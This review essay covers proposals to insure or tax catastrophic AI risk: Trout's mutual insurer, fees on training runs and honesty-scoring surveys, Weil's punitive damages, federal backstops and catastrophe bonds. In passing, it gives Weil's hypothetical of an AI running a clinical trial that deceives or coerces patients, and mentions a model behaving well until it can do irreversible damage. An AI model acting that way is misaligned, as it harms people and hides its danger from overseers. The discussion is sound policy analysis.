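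### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

Barring captives without providing an alternative could therefore halt frontier AI development, which Trout does not want. He would prefer that developers form a mutual. It would return any surplus to them, so premiums should be lower, and they could lend it engineers who understand the technology. If they failed to cooperate, the government would force insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association. Developers would pay more and have less control under that arrangement, so Trout hopes the threat alone would push them to form a mutual.

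A leading developer could easily pay the premium, which would be $200 million a year at 10% of a $2 billion limit. Fortune put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in December 2026, so the premium would be about 0.4% of it. In 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion, it would have been about 5%. For Mistral, a smaller developer, the same premium would be nearly seven times the revenue Trout reports. He suggests that if the mandate covered smaller companies, the required cover could depend on their level of activity.

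Raising enough money for claims would be harder. If five developers each paid $200 million, the mutual would collect $1 billion in its first year, half of what it might owe for one accident. It would need help from other insurers or the right to demand more from its members after a disaster, when they might all be short of money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to fill the gap that traditional insurance leaves. Investors in these bonds generally earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

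Developers might also find it harder to run a mutual than nuclear utilities did. Most utilities served separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and might not want a rival's engineers inspecting their models. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Trout (2026) points out that American law already exempts insurers from many federal antitrust rules. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

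In the Lawfare article, Trout also puts less emphasis on compulsion. In 2025 he wanted a mandate that would lead the industry to form a mutual. He now suggests that the government could first endorse a voluntary mutual and impose a mandate only if that fails. This would be easier to enact, but his research gives little reason to expect it to work. In 2025 he wrote that a specialised insurer was unlikely to form by default, and the nuclear utilities waited until after Three Mile Island to form theirs.

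### Can insurers tell a safe developer from a reckless one?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI developers safer, because insurers have struggled for more than two decades to improve their customers' cybersecurity. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged a customer's security mainly from long questionnaires, which missed important technical details, and competition discouraged them from asking for anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult, since even a victim may not know that AI played a part in an attack.

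Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers can require precautions even when they can't price them. Cyber insurers now commonly insist on multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm their identity in more than one way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making it standard. In the Lawfare article, Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and AI insurers could test models directly, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Such tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but insurers can't use them to work out how often that behaviour will cause a disaster or how much the disaster will cost.

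His other reply is that even crude premiums discourage risky activity. If the premium rises with the number of customers or the scale of deployment, a developer has a reason to expand more slowly, even if the insurer can't tell how careful it is. This is right in principle, but the effect would be tiny at the prices Trout expects. If OpenAI's business and premium both doubled, it would pay another $200 million a year for another $50 billion in revenue, based on Fortune's revenue figure. A premium large enough to slow OpenAI down would probably require a much higher coverage limit, which private insurers won't sell. The safety benefit would have to come mainly from inspections, research and required precautions, where Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about insurers' expertise matter most.

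Misuse by criminals is another difficulty. Trout's better mandate names chemical and biological harms, which he notes are especially likely to involve criminals, but he also says that insurers struggle to prevent intentional harm. Insurers could still have some influence, because they would be covering the developer's liability for someone else's crime and could require the developer to screen users or make the model refuse dangerous requests. But criminals adapt to such measures, as cyberattackers do, so insurers' prices and precautions are least likely to be reliable for this part of the mandate.

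### Would insurers weaken public regulation?

An insurer can reduce its losses by lobbying against liability as well as by preventing accidents. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. But larger awards would give insurers even more reason to lobby. The study is also weak evidence of how a mutual insurer owned by some of the world's richest technology companies would behave, since it would have much more money and a narrower interest.

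The other worry is that governments will leave AI safety to insurers and never develop the expertise to regulate it themselves. In 2025 Trout called this concern "very warranted" and said it needed a paper of its own. He argued that private and public regulation can support each other, because insurers can try out safety standards that governments later make compulsory, and the threat of government action can keep private regulators strict.

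But in the Lawfare article he writes that the challenge of regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market". A government that followed this advice might lose the staff and knowledge it needs to make its threats credible. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments start by requiring companies to report risks and incidents. They acknowledge that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in choosing safeguards, but mandatory reports would help both, and governments could require them before any insurer sells a $2 billion policy.

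## Who would answer for losses too large to insure?

Suppose an AI model causes $300 billion of damage to third parties. Its developer has a $2 billion insurance policy, and the law caps its liability at $200 billion. (This example is invented. Trout discusses the policy and the cap in separate papers.) The insurer pays $2 billion and the developer owes another $198 billion. The remaining $100 billion is above the cap, so the victims bear it unless the state helps them. If the developer goes bankrupt and the victims recover only $50 billion from its assets, they or the state bear $248 billion.

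| Who bears the loss | Developer can pay | Developer goes bankrupt | Developer goes bankrupt and its rivals must make up the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer | $198 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Other developers | Nothing | Nothing | $148 billion |
| Victims or the state | $100 billion | $248 billion | $100 billion |

The last column applies shared residual liability (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), under which frontier developers would jointly owe whatever a bankrupt competitor could not pay. This would give them a financial reason to monitor each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its options for catastrophic risk. But in this example, four surviving developers would owe $37 billion each, probably just as customers and investors were losing confidence in AI, so one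 bankruptcy could cause others.

The losses could also be far larger. Experts worry that AI could help someone start a pandemic, and Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, 80 times the cap in the example. He argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave the victims of such a disaster without help, or to let a critical industry collapse, so in effect it already insures AI developers for free.

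### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants developers to pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. In his 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes doing this through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation, normally to punish outrageous conduct. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that points to a much larger danger.

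In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer presumably believed that the system would behave as intended, and was lucky to discover its mistake so cheaply. If training and deploying the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would pay one-millionth of the value of human extinction, on top of compensating the patients. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

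share = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's harm, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

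Suppose N is $10 billion, and one patient suffered $1 million of the $100 million in total harm. She would receive $100 million in punitive damages if precautions against her injury were about as useful as average at reducing the larger risk, or $50 million if they were half as useful. A developer that prevented some of the injuries without reducing the larger risk would still owe the full $10 billion.

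Weil defines C<sub>T</sub> as the harm expected in advance, but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. This could make the damages much too low. If there was only a one-in-ten chance of an accident that led to a lawsuit, a developer who would owe N after the accident would expect beforehand to pay only a tenth of N. The court would have to charge ten times N for the expected payment to equal N.

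Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, made four objections to Weil's proposal:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages. It might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would require a major change across all of tort law.
- Smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks might be difficult to find.
- Courts' estimates of the correlation would be ad hoc and would vary widely.
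- The signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Weil accepts part of the objection about correlated harms. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he writes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For example, if a model behaved well until it could do irreversible damage, courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

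Weil suggests that courts use tests of the model to make their estimates. For each route to catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model was capable of taking it, and the chance that it would do so if it could. The expected harm from all these routes would give a minimum value for N. This should make verdicts less arbitrary, but nobody can check such tests against a record of real catastrophes.

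Weil has since put more emphasis on insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that compulsory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind their assessments of risk. This brings him close to Trout, but the objections remain, because punitive damages are meant for losses too large to insure. He has not dropped punitive damages. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose them alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Weil co-wrote, records a disagreement: limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but Weil wants to expand them.

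### A fee for every training run

Trout's own solution in 2024 was for the government to insure developers and charge them according to the risk. He called this the AI Disaster Insurance Program. It would work as follows:

1. Any developer training a model above a certain level of "effective compute" must join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods.
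2. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. Perhaps once a year, the government asks independent experts and the developers themselves how likely each disaster is.
4. The government uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. Developers pay a fee for every training run, and cannot train a new frontier model unless they took part in the last survey.
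5. If a disaster happens, the government pays the losses for which the developer is liable.

For example, if the survey estimate were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a particular training run, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. The developer would have to pay it even if the disaster would bankrupt the company. Trout prefers this arrangement to government reinsurance (insurance for insurers) because it would let the government influence developers directly.

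The government also charged nuclear operators for its indemnity, setting the fee by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout points out that an operator couldn't reduce this fee by running the plant more carefully. The fee he proposes could have the same fault. He recommends basing it on effective compute, and his sample survey question covers the risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute, not a particular company's safeguards. A careful developer and a careless one could then pay the same. Those running the survey could ask about each company separately, but outside experts would know much less about the risk from a particular company.

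For existential risks, such as human extinction, the fee would work as a tax, not insurance, because no government would be left to compensate victims and no victims would be left to compensate. But the fee could make developers more careful, because they would pay more for riskier training runs. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm their activities do to others.

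Such a tax is very hard to set at the right level. If eight billion lives are valued at only $1 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean a tax of $8 billion per training run. A one-in-a-thousand chance would mean $8 trillion, which would amount to a ban. Some AI leaders' estimates of catastrophic risk are higher still, so the government would have to decide whether it was willing to stop frontier development based on a survey.

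### Paying experts to be honest

Since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see which expert was right, Trout would reward honesty with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. Each expert picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each possible answer. The government pays experts according to their scores:

score = ln(x̄<sub>k</sub> ÷ ȳ<sub>k</sub>) + α × Σ<sub>j</sub> x̄<sub>j</sub> ln(y<sub>j</sub> ÷ x̄<sub>j</sub>)

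Here k is the expert's answer, x̄<sub>k</sub> is the share of respondents who gave it, and ȳ<sub>k</sub> is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. The first term therefore rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Suppose everyone predicted that 15% would give an answer. If 30% do, each person who gave it gains ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If only 7.5% do, each loses about 0.69.

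The second term penalises wrong predictions. It compares the expert's predicted share for each answer, y<sub>j</sub>, with the actual share. The size of the penalty is set by α, a positive number. If there are two answers and α is 1, the penalty for predicting 15% and 85% when the result is 30% and 70% is about 0.07.

The method rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. An expert who believes that a risk is 1 in 1,000 will usually expect more colleagues to share that estimate than an expert who believes it is 1 in a million. She therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common her view is, so her honest answer has the best expected score. This requires a large group whose members start from similar background beliefs, draw similar conclusions from the same opinion, and care only about their scores. Each must also believe that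 most of the others are honest. Even then, the method rewards sincere answers rather than correct ones, so experts who all share a mistake score best by reporting it.

Developers don't care only about their scores, because they can save on fees by understating the risk. Trout suggests three remedies, and each has a difficulty:

- **Much larger rewards for high scores.** The reward has to exceed what a developer could save by lying, which might be many millions of dollars.
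- **Ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee.** Its answers still affect its competitors' fees, so it now has a reason to exaggerate the risk.
- **Making sure that most respondents are independent experts.** This makes general honesty more believable, but it also gives less weight to the developers' private knowledge, which was the reason for including them.

Trout would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers modestly. But there are only a handful of developers, so they could easily arrange secret agreements. He would bar participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because the method fails if they already know what others will say. Yet they could learn much the same thing from the previous year's survey or from surveys that outsiders publish. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. One of the studies he cites appeared in a marketing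 journal, and consumer research is very different from asking companies about disasters that could cost them billions.

### Funding safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for the shared safety research that developers underfund. Under quadratic funding, developers choose which projects to support and the government tops up their contributions:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

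If four developers give a project $1 million each, the square root of each gift is 1,000. The sum of the roots is 4,000, and its square sets the project's total funding at $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing.

The formula favours research that several developers find useful. Suppose a project benefits four developers equally. Without a top-up, each receives only a quarter of the benefit of any dollar it gives, so it gives too little. With the top-up, if all four contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about $4. That developer's quarter of the benefit from $4 is as large as the whole benefit from $1, so its own interest matches the group's.

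The formula also rewards cheating. A developer could turn $4 million into $16 million by secretly splitting it among four apparently separate donors. Four real developers could also collude by each giving $1 million to each of their four projects. Each developer would spend $4 million, and its own project would receive $16 million. The government would pay $48 million in total, but it would have paid nothing if each developer had funded only its own project. Trout says the scheme needs defences against both kinds of abuse. The mutual he wants developers to form could make collusion easier, since the same few companies would meet regularly to discuss safety.

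### A government backstop

Trout still wants the government to cover the largest losses, but he is now less committed to a particular mechanism. In his 2025 article, he says that a well-designed backstop could work like a Pigouvian tax, while a poor one would create severe moral hazard. He suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help set the price, but says they need considerable work. They would be especially unsuited to existential risks, because nobody would survive extinction to collect a winning bet.

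On his mentoring page for AI safety researchers, Trout says he wants to design a federal backstop for disasters costing more than about $10 billion. He asks whether the government should insure developers directly or reinsure their insurers, and whether it should charge for the risk or require better security. He calls forecasting the risk the "critical challenge", so the problem that the Bayesian Truth Serum was meant to solve in 2024 is still open.

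*Underwriting the Agent Economy* leans towards keeping private insurers and an industry mutual, with the government covering losses beyond their limits. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency and premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent for this structure and note that it has earned the government a modest profit. But no American nuclear accident has been large enough to test the government's promise under the Act, which has since lapsed for large reactors.

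CSIS also proposes layers modelled on Price-Anderson, but wants Congress to introduce the federal layer in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses private insurers won't cover. Congress would then define in law which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and who certifies that the conditions have been met. As a warning, CSIS cites a dispute of about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack, which was settled only in 2024, about seven years after the attack.

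Careful definitions are worth having, but waiting for data is riskier because reports of ordinary failures may reveal little about catastrophes, and a catastrophe could happen before the backstop is ready. Trout therefore wants a design prepared in advance. CSIS also says a backstop would cost nothing if private insurance proved sufficient and the government never had to pay. That overlooks moral hazard, since a free guarantee can make developers less careful even in years without a disaster.

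The version CSIS discusses has roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would have to cover about $280 billion of the $300 billion loss in the opening example. Such a backstop is therefore mostly a public guarantee, and whether it subsidises developers depends on what the government charges for it.

Catastrophe bonds would reduce the government's share only slightly. Under Daniel Reti and Weil's proposal in AI Frontiers, the interest a developer pays investors would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand 10–14% in return. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350–500 million of cover. They suggest the market might grow to $3–5 billion within years, which is still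 less than 2% of a $300 billion loss.

Reti and Weil also hope the bonds would show what investors think of the risk. They argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also decline to buy because they knew too little to judge the risk, or because a disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues reply that developers know far more than investors, so somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk before the bonds could be sold.
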